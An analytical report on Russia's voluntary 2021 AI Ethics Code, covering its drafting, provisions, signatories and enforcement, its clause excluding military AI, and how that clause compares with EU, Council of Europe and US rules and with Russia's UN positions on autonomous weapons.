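# Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code and Its Exclusion of Military AI

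## How the code was made, what it asks and how it is carried out

The Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary set of principles for the people and organisations that build, buy, operate or regulate AI systems in Russia. The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies, led the drafting. Its members signed the code in Moscow on 26 October 2021, along with state corporations, universities and private firms. The preamble limits the code to AI systems used exclusively for civilian purposes. Other documents set out Russian policy on military AI. Signing creates no legal duty. Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, and a commission run by the AI Alliance keeps the register and issues guidance.

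### From the national strategy to the signing

The code grew out of state planning. Presidential Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019 approved a national strategy for developing AI up to 2030, and in August 2020 the government added a framework for regulating AI and robotics. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, describe the resulting approach as a hybrid of statute, ethical rules and technical standards. All three work at Sberbank (now usually called Sber), the state-run bank that helped to write the code, and Neznamov chairs the commission that carries it out, so theirs is an insiders' account.

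In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for the AI field and stressed that professionals and business should help shape it, according to *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, a report by the state news agency TASS. This put the industry in charge of the text, which the AI Alliance wrote jointly with the Analytical Center, an expert body under the Russian government, and the Ministry of Economic Development. The Alliance's members at the time were Sber, the search company Yandex, the social media company VK, the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund.

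In its statement on the adoption, the AI Alliance also credited the Presidential Administration with support. It said experts and the public had discussed the text at the organisation Digital Economy, the upper house of parliament and the Civic Chamber, a consultative body. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the process involved more than 500 experts and more than 300 proposals, as reported in TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). His figures don't show how many of the proposals led to changes.

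The first organisations signed the code at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Besides the Alliance's own members, they included the telecoms company Rostelecom, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security software firm InfoWatch and the property platform Cian. HSE University, whose experts helped draft the code, also signed, as did the Kurchatov Institute and several other universities and research centres.

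The organisers openly gave commercial reasons for the code. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank said it would increase public trust in AI and so help the country's AI industry expand. Tatiana Matveeva, who headed the president's directorate for information technology, expected the code to help Russian products enter foreign markets, and added that it should stay open to revision.

On 16 December 2021 Putin approved a list of instructions following an AI conference the month before. Neznamov and colleagues cite the list for its items on liability for harm and on developers' access to data. Another item called for more organisations to join the code.

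### What the six groups of principles ask

The adopted code has 32 numbered provisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, repeated the Analytical Center's description of a code with 33 points. Twenty-three of the adopted provisions are principles, in six groups, and the other nine deal with how the code applies. The provisions address "AI actors", meaning everyone involved in a system's life cycle, including developers, customers, data providers, operators and the people who write the regulations. The 2021 text includes foreigners if the system operates in Russia or affects people there.

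It can be hard to tell from the English how firm a given provision is. The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, mostly distinguishes *dolzhny* ("must") from *rekomenduetsya* ("it is recommended"). The 2021 translation, AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, often renders "must" as "should", which makes firm rules look weaker. In provision 5.1, on comparing AI systems fairly, it makes the opposite error and renders a recommendation as "should". A later English version for international use, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), corrects the error in 5.1. The preamble, however, describes the code's content as recommendations, which limits the force of even a "must".

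The first group concerns human interests and rights. Provision 1.1 requires AI actors to treat people and their rights and freedoms as the highest value, and makes this the main test of whether an actor behaves ethically. Provisions 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5 all refer to human rights, though *Ethical codes of AI development and use* (Savvina, 2025), a Russian philosopher's comparison of four such documents, mistakenly claims that the Russian code does not mention them as such.

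Provision 1.4 requires AI actors to take measures to check that their algorithms and datasets do not *intentionally* discriminate. This requirement does not cover unintended bias, which can come from skewed training data. The provision only recommends tools that detect and prevent discrimination by race, gender, political views, age and so on. If an AI actor openly declares that a system works differently for different groups of users, the difference does not count as discrimination. On this wording, a lender that published separate terms for separate age groups would comply with the code, though Provision 1.3 would still hold it to Russian law.

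Two provisions of the code cover risk assessment. Provision 1.5 recommends that AI actors assess a system's social consequences and its effects on human rights, and monitor them over the long term. For critical applications "in special cases", it welcomes assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, if this harms neither the system's performance nor the developer's trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov, a lawyer at HSE University who took part in the drafting, said that the code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment", but the provision only welcomes one. Provision 2.1, in the second group, is firmer. An actor's attention to ethics must be proportionate to the risk, and a scientifically grounded forecast must accompany decisions on AI that matter to society and the state. The provision does not specify who should make or check the forecast.

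The second group, on responsibility in building and using AI, also contains the strictest rule in the code. Under provision 2.4, AI actors must not allow anyone to use AI to harm human life or health, property or the environment. The provision also declares unacceptable ("prohibited" in the later English version) any use, including design and testing, of a system capable of purposefully causing such harm. Read literally, this would cover many ordinary machines, and the code gives no test for what counts as "capable".

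Provision 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems, meaning systems that repeatedly improve themselves, but its text does not mention self-improvement. It recommends that AI actors cooperate to identify ways someone might create universal or "strong" AI and to prevent the threats such systems carry. It also says the state should control the use of "strong" AI. No agency is named and "strong" is not defined, so the sentence is a statement of principle about who should be in charge.

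The third group makes humans answerable for what AI systems do. Provision 3.1 calls for comprehensive human supervision, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, and for a way to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". Its Russian verb is *sleduet* ("ought to"), which falls between the two main registers. Provision 3.2 unconditionally bars AI actors from handing responsible moral choice to a system and requires that a person always answer for the consequences of the system's work. "Person" includes legal entities, so a company can be answerable without any individual being identified. The code again only recommends working out which participant is responsible for which stage.

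The short fourth group requires AI actors to use systems for their stated purpose and to encourage safe and ethical development. By contrast, every provision in the fifth and sixth groups is a recommendation. The fifth places the development of AI above the interests of competition and encourages developers to warn each other of critical vulnerabilities and to share data. The sixth has a heading about maximum transparency and truthfulness, but its main provision, 6.1, recommends only that AI actors give users reliable information about a system's benefits, harms and limits. Provision 2.5, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, is worded just as weakly.

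### How an organisation joins, and what follows

An organisation that wants to join applies to the Commission for the Implementation of the Code. The AI Alliance runs the Commission's secretariat. The Commission considers the application and enters the organisation in a public register, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*. The first organisations listed are Sber, Yandex, VK and MTS. By joining, an organisation agrees to follow the code's recommendations.

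An organisation that joins the code then appoints an AI ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying it out and is the contact on ethical questions. The code recommends making the appointment on joining if possible, or within two months. The organisation may also set up an internal ethics commission for disputed cases.

The Commission can form working groups from business, science and government. The code's website, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, lists seven, including ones for medicine, education and justice. It also lists Neznamov of Sberbank as the Commission's chairman. The members include academics and lawyers as well as managers from Yandex, MTS and the mobile operator Beeline, so large signatories help to interpret the rules they have signed.

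Most of what the Commission produces is guidance, which the code provided for. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional account by the organisers of a signing ceremony, lists guidelines on digital replicas of people, recommender systems and autonomous transport, a separate ethics code for healthcare, and a 2024 White Paper in which more than 90 experts worked through 42 issues. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission said that telling people they are interacting with AI is desirable but should not be a universal requirement.

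Certification is voluntary too. Provision 2.8 allows AI actors to set up schemes that test systems against Russian standards and the code, and to label the systems that pass. Neznamov and colleagues describe one such scheme, Intellimetrics, which is registered with the federal standards agency. It tests AI algorithms under national technical standards to guarantee that they perform as advertised in a given setting. A certificate of that kind would show that a product works, but it would be little evidence that the maker respects provision 1.4 or 3.2.

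The code sets no penalty for breaking a provision and has no procedure for removing a signatory from the register or for handling complaints. The website has since added a form through which anyone can report unethical use of AI, with a promise that the message will be reviewed and answered. One working group has the task of assessing whether signatories comply, but the code sets no consequences for those that don't.

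The code does offer an incentive. Joining and following it "may be taken into account" when someone provides support measures, or in other dealings with an AI actor. This could matter a good deal in Russia, where the state is a large funder and customer of technology companies. But the provision names no fund or ministry and does not specify how much weight to give to joining and following the code, so its value depends on whether an official or business partner decides to look at the register.

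### Who has signed

On the day of the signing, Chernyshenko promised more than 100 signatories by the end of 2021. Weeks later, the website's news from that autumn's AI Journey conference gave a total of about 30. The numbers below separate new signatories from running totals, which press reports on the code tend to mix. The 2024 numbers come from *Russia* (2024) by DataGuidance, a legal news service, which quotes the government's National Center for AI. The June 2025 numbers come from AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) and the Global Digital Forum.

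| Date | New signatories | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Journey, autumn 2021 | 8 | about 30 | AI Alliance |
| 2023 | 39 | more than 200 | AI Alliance |
| September 2024 | 423 | 820 | DataGuidance |
| June 2025 | 33, from 22 countries | over 900 | AI Alliance, Global Digital Forum |
| Latest counter, undated | not given | 1,294 | AI Alliance |

More than half of the September 2024 total joined at a single event that month, the International Technology Congress. Mass signings like this make the total a poor measure of commitment. Nothing obliged the 423 organisations to review their products against the code, and it is hard to believe that each of them had done so that week.

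The foreign signatories reflect a policy of promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad, an aim set in the national strategy as Putin revised it in February 2024. The later English text of the code fits that aim. It replaces the 2021 version's reference to the legislation of the Russian Federation with one to national legislation in general, and changes the "national school" of AI development to an international one.

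### Whether a voluntary code binds anyone

Some of the code's provisions bind companies, but only because they repeat the law. Provision 1.3 requires AI actors to obey Russian legislation and provision 2.6 requires them to obey the rules on personal data, which they would have to do even if they hadn't signed the code. The rest fit Savvina's account of ethics codes in general, which is that breaches of them will always be more common than breaches of the law because morality, unlike law, provides for no sanctions. She adds that such codes also declare values and set a direction, as much of this one does.

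Papyshev and Yarime (2022) take a harsher view in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia to find out why the country had settled on unenforceable principles and self-regulation. They attribute the choice partly to large technology companies, which strongly influenced the policy and saw a chance to escape oversight by removing concrete measures from it. They also attribute it to the government, which was lifting barriers for local IT firms to protect them from the effects of sanctions and believed that putting innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public.

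Papyshev and Yarime call the outcome a "regulatory gift" from the state to the industry. A regulatory gift differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a regulator away from the public interest, because the government gives it deliberately and thinks it is serving the public. They warn that the gift may still harm the public by enabling ethics washing, where companies use ethical commitments to look responsible while carrying on as before.

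The study's fifty interviews, a respectable number for a small policy community, are good evidence of why people chose a policy but weaker evidence of what companies did afterwards. The study identifies an opportunity for ethics washing, and it was published in December 2022, before most of the Commission's guidance existed.

Neznamov and colleagues argue for flexible rules because regulation has to balance the interests of everyone involved and give developers incentives, while still identifying and reducing risks. They present Russia as having chosen not to adopt a comprehensive law like the European Union's AI Act. In their account, the code is one layer among several, some of which are binding law. Since 2023, online services have had to disclose that they use recommender algorithms. Since 2024, companies testing AI in regulatory sandboxes, where the state suspends some ordinary rules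 for an experiment, have had to insure their liability for harm to life, health or property. These obligations suggest that Russia does not regulate AI through ethics alone.

But they don't show that the code itself has any effect. Neznamov and colleagues also report that the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in a 2021 survey to 22% in 2023. One would expect such a fall if the industry had been treated favourably.

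Five years on, the public record confirms that government and industry committed to the code, but it doesn't show whether companies follow it in practice. The website reports signings, awards, recommendations and meetings, but no case of a company changing a product or dropping a project because of the code, which would be the most useful evidence. Ethics officers may settle problems inside their companies without outsiders hearing of it. In November 2021, CNA thought the commitment of government and industry might make the code a norm in Russian business, but noted that large corporations already relying on AI could find it hard to put into practice.

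Ibragimov had predicted that the code would also gain influence by having its provisions adopted into technical standards and law. Russia's new framework law on AI allows a first check of that prediction. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, according to ПрофиСинема's *Владимир Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), and it governs the development and use of large foundation models, as Kuznetsov (2026) reports in *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*. The code covers only what legislation leaves unregulated, so the law narrows the code's scope somewhat.

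Little of the code's protection for individuals seems to have been carried over into the law. The law creates two categories of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national", and requires both to comply with legislation and with traditional spiritual and moral values, according to Goncharuk (2026), in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*. Labelling of AI-generated content remains voluntary, as bne IntelliNews reports in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

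In the same article, Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of InfoWatch, one of the code's first signatories, complained that the law "almost entirely lacks protections for citizens' rights", including the rights to be informed and to be protected from autonomous decisions by technical systems. She also said that it would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, though as a rival and a lobbyist she has an interest in saying so. But the rights she listed overlap with provisions 2.5 and 3.1 of the code, and if she reads the law correctly, following those provisions remains voluntary. Two weeks after the law took effect, Chernyshenko still cited the code when he told an audience of young people that humans bear responsibility for decisions based on AI's recommendations, as RT reported in *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

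## The clause that limits the code to civilian AI

The civilian-use clause is a single sentence in the preamble. In AI Alliance's 2021 translation, the code's recommendations are "designed for artificial intelligence systems" that are "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". The Russian original reads *рассчитаны на системы искусственного интеллекта ... применяемые исключительно в гражданских (не военных) целях*. The participle *применяемые* ("used" or "applied") refers to how people use a system. The word *предназначенные* ("intended") would instead have referred to the purpose a system was designed for.

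The preamble gives no reason for the limit. One would expect a civilian scope from companies and economic officials who wanted public trust and exports, but this explanation is an inference.

The next sentence of the preamble allows sector documents to expand the code's provisions for particular groups of AI actors, as the separate healthcare code does. Someone could in principle write a military supplement, but the sentence doesn't mention one, and the supplement would have to build on recommendations that cover only civilian use.

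### What changed in the later English version

The clause itself hardly changed between the 2021 translation and AI Alliance's later international version, but the text around it did.

| Passage | 2021 translation | International version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-use clause | "civil (not military) purposes" | "civil (nonmilitary) purposes" |
| What the code leaves to other rules | Matters under Russian legislation or technical regulation | Matters under national legislation and international rules, or technical regulation |
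| Who is an AI actor | Anyone involved with a system that operates in Russia or affects people there | Anyone involved with a system, with no territorial limit |
| What the code takes into account | Russian law and strategies, including the National Security Strategy, and treaties Russia has ratified | The AI actors' own national legislation, and international treaties |

The later version adds the phrase "international rules," and international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is a body of such rules. Read literally, this version would exclude whatever that law regulates from the code, even without the civilian-use clause.

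Neither version defines "civil" or "military". The 2021 text refers readers to Russian regulations and planning documents on AI for definitions, and the later text refers them to international acts. The code has signatories in more than twenty countries, so a company in Belarus and one in Nigeria could distinguish civil from military AI differently and both believe they were following the code.

The AI Alliance's website summarizes the limit as "The Code applies only to civil developments". This makes coverage depend on how a system was developed, whereas the clause makes it depend on how people use the system. By the website's wording, the code would still cover a model built for hospitals after an army adopted it, but the clause would exclude at least the army's use. Where the two differ, the code's own text is the better guide.

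### Two readings of "exclusively"

The clause excludes systems based on their use, regardless of who signs the code. The definition of AI actors doesn't exclude defence ministries or arms makers, so an arms maker could sign the code for its payroll software. If a bank signed, the code would not cover a system the bank built for the army.

It is less clear whether the code covers dual-use systems, which can serve both civilian and military purposes. If the clause applies to each use separately, the code covers a system's civilian uses but not its military ones. If the clause applies to the system as a whole, a single military use removes even the civilian uses from the code, because the system is no longer used *exclusively* for civilian purposes.

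The whole-system reading is closer to the ordinary sense of the word. If the drafters had wanted to treat each use separately, "used for civil purposes" would have been enough. But the whole-system reading would let a developer free a product from the code by selling one copy to an army, perhaps without its civilian customers finding out. It also fits badly with the sentence before the clause, which extends the code to design, construction and piloting. A system at the design stage has no users yet, so its developer can only go by expected uses, which may change after release.

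The use-by-use reading is more workable, but it makes "exclusively" nearly redundant. How much the two readings differ depends on what counts as one system, which the code doesn't settle either. If each installation counts as a separate system, the readings give almost the same answers.

The clause also mentions only military purposes, not the police or the security services. Since the words in brackets explain "civil" as "not military", police use counts as civilian. The code would therefore cover an armed police robot, and provision 2.4, the rule against harm, would make it unacceptable. The drafters may not have thought through this consequence. Intelligence services are harder to classify, because the same agency may track both criminal gangs and foreign armies.

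### Four illustrations

The four cases below are hypothetical and serve only to test the wording.

If a developer sells a navigation model to a courier firm for delivery drones and to the army for military drones, the code applies to each use separately and covers only the delivery drones. The developer must protect these against outside interference under provision 2.7, and the courier firm ought to keep them under human supervision under 3.1. The sale to the army doesn't breach the code, because the clause limits all of the code's recommendations to civilian AI. That includes the first sentence of provision 2.4, which would otherwise arguably forbid the sale because it says developers must not allow their technology to do harm.

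The shared software is a harder case because Provision 5.3 encourages developers to warn each other of critical vulnerabilities, and a warning about the delivery drone could show an enemy how to attack the military one. If the flaw is a state secret, developers would probably have to stay silent, because Provision 2.6 requires AI actors to obey the law on protected secrets. The whole-system reading avoids this conflict only by excluding the delivery drones from the code as well.

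City police might use a face recognition system first, and an army might adopt it later. While only the police use it, the code covers it on either reading of the clause. The developer must check that the system doesn't intentionally discriminate, and provision 3.1 calls for a way to cancel legally significant decisions, such as detaining someone because of a match. When the army starts using the system to identify people at checkpoints, the code doesn't cover that use.

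On the whole-system reading, the code would stop covering the police use on the same day, and people stopped in the city would lose a safeguard because of a purchase they had nothing to do with. If the army later stopped using the system, the code would presumably cover it again, since the Russian participle refers to present use. The police part of this example is realistic because two Russian developers of face recognition, NtechLab and VisionLabs, are registered signatories.

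Whether the code covers a general language model licensed to a defence ministry depends on the model's purpose, not on who the customer is. If officials use the model to summarise reconnaissance reports, the purpose is plainly military. If they use it to answer letters about pensions, the purpose looks civilian, though someone could argue that everything a defence ministry does serves a military end. Provision 4.1 requires AI actors to keep to a system's stated purpose, so a licence that listed the permitted tasks would help to show which of them the code covers.

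This case is also the strongest argument against the whole-system reading. If the underlying model counts as the system, a single military licence would remove the public chatbot built on it, and all its civilian users, from the code. Companies that develop language models, such as Sber and Yandex, are unlikely to have meant to sign a code that could so easily stop applying to their products.

**A weapon that selects targets** has a purely military purpose, so the code excludes it on both readings. Without the clause, a weapon that selects people as targets would violate provision 2.4, which rules out even designing or testing a system capable of purposefully harming people. Testing and human supervision would not change this, even if an officer approved every shot.

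Unlike provision 2.4, international humanitarian law permits attacks on combatants and military objectives, and regulates them through rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Provision 2.4 has no such rules. It doesn't distinguish soldiers from passers-by or set out how much incidental harm an attack may cause. Most weapons would breach it, though a system that shot down only unmanned missiles might not, since the provision protects people, the environment and the property of citizens and legal entities, and a foreign state's missile is none of these.

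A code that covered weapons would therefore have needed a different rule on harm, as well as rules on who may be attacked and who controls the attack. Simply deleting the clause would have turned the code into a promise by its signatories not to build AI weapons. The drafters could have written separate military rules or an exception to 2.4, but they left the subject out.

### Signatories with both kinds of work

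The clause excludes military uses of AI, not organisations that do military work, so a company can sign the code and still make weapons. The clearest example is Rosatom, which builds and runs nuclear power stations and is also responsible for Russia's nuclear weapons complex. Its signature would cover software that monitors a civilian reactor, but nothing to do with warheads. AI Alliance's website lists a Rosatom representative in the working group that collects best practices, so the corporation also helps interpret the code for others.

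The register is little help with most other signatories because it lists names without describing what each organisation makes or which of its systems the code covers. Skoltech and MIPT, two technical universities in the Moscow region, were among the first to adopt the code, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021). The register doesn't show whether they, or the electronics firms and engineering institutes further down the list, do defence research.

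When an organisation does both civilian and military work, its signature is not evidence for or against how it conducts the military work. The code doesn't require it to keep civilian and military teams apart, or to tell civilian customers that a product now has a military version. The signatory decides for itself whether a system is civilian or military. It also appoints the ethics officer, the person best placed to question that decision.

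### How European and American texts treat defence

Civilian AI rules commonly leave out defence. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved.

The word "exclusively" appears here too, but it qualifies the *excluded* uses, whereas in the Russian clause it qualifies the *included* ones. A system with both military and civilian purposes therefore stays within the Act, as recital 24 (part of the explanatory text before the articles) confirms, but might fall outside the Russian code. If the Russian code had instead excluded systems "used exclusively for military purposes", most of the difficulty in the first three illustrations would not arise.

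The EU exclusion is wider in another respect, because it extends to national security. It can therefore include the work of intelligence services, though ordinary law enforcement is not excluded. Unlike the preamble of the Russian code, the recital also gives reasons for the exclusion: member states are responsible for national security, and public international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

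The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, also from 2024, defines its exclusion by subject. Article 3 places matters relating to national defence outside the convention's scope. Countries that join need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion follows from the Council's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of its remit. Article 3 has no test for dual-use systems comparable to the EU's.

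The United States has separate AI principles for defence, which the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under these five principles, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the five forbids building a system that can harm people, which supports the point about provision 2.4 that rules written for armed forces regulate the use of force rather than prohibit it outright.

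*Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared the AI principles of 26 states and found that by early 2023 only the United States and the United Kingdom had adopted a set specifically for defence. France, Australia and Canada had other instruments for military AI, such as road maps and risk guidelines. The study included the remaining states because their general principles did not exclude defence, and left out Russia's code because of its civilian-use clause.

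Anand and Deng found that nine of the 26 states had a principle that people should not develop AI to harm or deceive humans. A state that adopts such a principle without excluding defence has to explain how its armed forces could comply, and Anand and Deng caution that some general principles may apply differently in defence or not at all. The Russian clause avoids this problem by limiting the code to civilian AI. It also rules out using the code as guidance for military AI, which Anand and Deng expected some states to do with their general national principles.

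### Whether newer Russian legislation repeats the exclusion

Russia's AI legislation went through several versions in 2025 and 2026. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) describes a draft under discussion in 2025 that sorted systems by risk and would have prohibited those that threatened the security of individuals, society or the state. The paper's summary doesn't mention a military exemption. Without one, such a prohibition might have raised the same problem for weapons as provision 2.4.

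A bill published on 18 March 2026 covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to the legal briefing *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that legislators then narrowed the subject from the whole AI market to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The result was Federal Law No. 243-FZ, the framework law of 26 July 2026.

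That law defines its scope by type of model, covering foundation models with at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the law excludes computer vision and highly specialised systems. Neither Denuo nor Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports an exclusion for military use, though summaries this short could easily omit one.

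The law's size threshold would treat the illustrations quite differently from the code's clause. The law would not cover the face recognition system, even while the police were using it, nor would it cover the navigation model if that model was narrow and specialised. It would cover the language model if that model was large enough, unless the law exempts military use. The law also lets the government decide where only "sovereign" or "national" models may operate, and Interfax mentions government information systems as one of the sensitive areas. If the government applied that power to the defence ministry, it would limit which language models the ministry could license, whether officials wanted them for reconnaissance or for pension letters.

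## What Russia says should govern military AI

In 2014, seven years before the code, Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for the use of military robotics. The best-known target from those years was to make 30% of combat power robotic by 2025. Many accounts attribute it to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates arms policy between the government and industry, but this is uncertain because others trace it to the ministry's own robotics programme. Some accounts also give the deadline as 2030.

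Russia also doesn't appear to have published a figure that would show whether it met the target. Cheap drones are now so common in the war in Ukraine that a count of individual machines might come close to 30%, but the target was for "combat power", which has no agreed unit. The target covered how many robots the forces should have and didn't address how they should use them.

In 2021, the year the code was signed, the defence ministry announced its own AI department. In 2022, the armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using weapons systems with AI technologies. This concept is the closest thing Russia has to a military counterpart of the code.

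### A concept that outsiders cannot read

Russia cited the 2022 concept in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, in a passage on how its forces observe international humanitarian law. The submission gave the concept's title and year but none of its content. Katarzyna Zysk, a Norwegian scholar of Russian defence policy, found that the text appeared to be classified.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the concept restricts attacks on people, whether an officer must approve each strike, or who tests a system before units receive it. They also can't check whether Russia gives its own forces the same rules it describes to the UN. In the same submission, Russia stated that its legislation "fully provides for" the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states approved by consensus in 2019, but it didn't name the laws.

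Many states keep military doctrine secret, and the concept's existence is some evidence that the armed forces have considered the subject. But because the concept is secret, Russia's UN papers are the fullest public account of its position, and diplomats wrote them to win a negotiation.

### Russia's UN papers from 2021 to 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The group decides by consensus, so a single party can block an outcome.

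In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, dated 27 September 2021, about four weeks before the code was signed, Russia opposed both a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on developing or using them. It argued that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons in full and does not need to be adapted for them.

Russia also argued that "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" could not be sufficient grounds for banning a weapon. Both phrases come from the Martens clause, which protects people in war where no treaty does and is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Russia's argument left room for ethics as one reason among several for a ban.

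Russia also argued that autonomy can reduce the harm that comes from an operator's errors, mental state, or "ethical, religious or moral values." Values can lead a soldier to break the law, for instance out of hatred for a religious group, but they can also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order, which Russia didn't mention. Russia repeated the argument in 2025, four years after Russian companies signed a code that bars AI actors from handing responsible moral choice to a machine.

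The 2025 submission answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI. Russia still saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions. It accepted human control as "an important constraint", but wanted each state to choose the form, and said that a state could ensure control by means other than direct control. It listed eight means:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
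- limits on how long, where and on what scale a system operates
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing in real operating conditions
- allowing only trained people to operate the system
- control over production
- control over disposal

Most of these take effect before anyone launches the weapon. Suppose an officer sends out a drone to find and destroy tanks within ten square kilometres over half an hour. On Russia's list, the limits on target type, area and time, along with earlier testing and training, could count as human control without anyone approving the strike itself.

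Russia separately says that a human operator or "the upper-level control system" should be able to change a weapon's mode of operation or shut it down. This is a real constraint, but the wording doesn't require a human to run the upper-level system. It is also unclear how firm the constraint is, because the list also includes deactivation as only one of eight possible means.

The official who assigned the drone's mission and ordered its use would be responsible for that use. Russia requires that official to know how the system works and to decide whether using it makes sense. States and individuals, including developers and manufacturers, are responsible for their decisions to develop and use such weapons. Most of this was already in the 2021 paper.

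In June 2026 the Russian Federation submitted a working paper for UN consultations on military AI in general. Much of it repeats Russia's earlier positions, but it goes further on ethics. Russia wrote that bringing ethical considerations and human rights law into the dialogue was "counterproductive" because they can't be an "absolute and sufficient basis" for restricting weapons and would complicate the analysis of humanitarian law. The first reason doesn't support the conclusion, since a consideration can be insufficient on its own and still belong in a discussion. In 2025 Russia had even asked for a definition of AI weapons that ethicists, among others, could understand.

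Russia also called it inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the talks, describing them as subjective and non-legal. Explainability means that people can understand why a system produced a result, and traceability means that they can reconstruct how it did so. Yet the same paper lists "increasing reliability" first among the methods of human control. Russia may accept reliability as an engineering aim but reject it as an international standard against which others could judge its weapons. Explainability is harder to set aside, because an official who must understand how a system functions needs some account of why it acts as it does.

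The June paper also calls for discussion of "a clear distinction between 'civil' and 'military' AI", which the Secretary-General had proposed as a topic. Like the code, the paper defines neither term. Russia probably wants this distinction to protect civilian technology. It opposes discriminatory export controls and wants equal access to AI for developing countries, and in 2021 it warned that weapons talks must not compromise research in "peaceful robotics". A clear boundary would help prevent weapons restrictions from applying to civilian research, much as the code's clause exempts weapons from civilian ethics.

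### How the papers compare with the code

| Subject | The code (civilian AI) | Russia's UN papers (military AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | A person or company always answers for the consequences; no handing over of moral choice | States and individuals answer for their decisions; the official who assigns the mission answers for use |
| Supervision | Comprehensive, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose | Human control is necessary, but each state chooses its form |
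| Harm | Systems capable of purposefully harming people are unacceptable | Force must comply with humanitarian law; AI can reduce accidental harm to civilians |
| Risk assessment | In proportion to the risk; outside assessment welcome in special cases | Part of design, development, testing and deployment; national legal review of new weapons |
| Transparency | Recommends reliable information for users | Voluntary exchange between states; no explainability or traceability as terms for the talks |
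| Standing of ethics | The basis of the whole document | Not sufficient for a ban (2021, 2025); "counterproductive" in the dialogue (2026) |

Although the code excludes military AI, both it and the military papers make people answerable for what a system does and let the degree or form of supervision vary. The military papers are more specific about responsibility because they single out a particular official, which the code does not do.

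Russia's position on military AI also resembles the code in its approach to outside scrutiny, which the code endorses only on conditions that protect the developer. Russia relies on Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. In the June 2026 paper, Russia points out that the article doesn't prescribe how to conduct these reviews or oblige a state to share their results. In 2021 it opposed a universal mandatory mechanism for them. A foreign government can therefore no more check a Russian weapons review than a customer can check whether a signatory complies with the code.

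No army could adopt provision 2.4, so the difference over harm was unavoidable. Russia could have avoided the difference over ethics by arguing that armed forces need ethical principles of their own, as the US Department of Defense did in 2020. Instead, it has tried to keep ethics out of the UN talks.

In June 2026 Russia rejected international help with ensuring that private firms comply with the law on military AI, and said that states should decide such matters themselves. Russia's own AI ethics code, however, doesn't cover companies' military AI, and its 2022 concept isn't public. Other Russian law still applies to arms makers, but no public text sets out what the state expects of AI in weapons.

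### Whether autonomous weapons need new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, has argued most persistently for a new treaty. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes two tiers of rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and would restrict the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

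The restrictions look much like Russia's own list. The hypothetical drone that hunts tanks for half an hour within a fixed area could be lawful under both, but the ICRC would make such limits compulsory, while Russia would leave them to each state. If the officer sent the same drone to hunt soldiers, the ICRC's first tier would ban it, while Russia would require only that its use comply with existing law. The two therefore disagree mainly about the bans and about whether anything should be binding.

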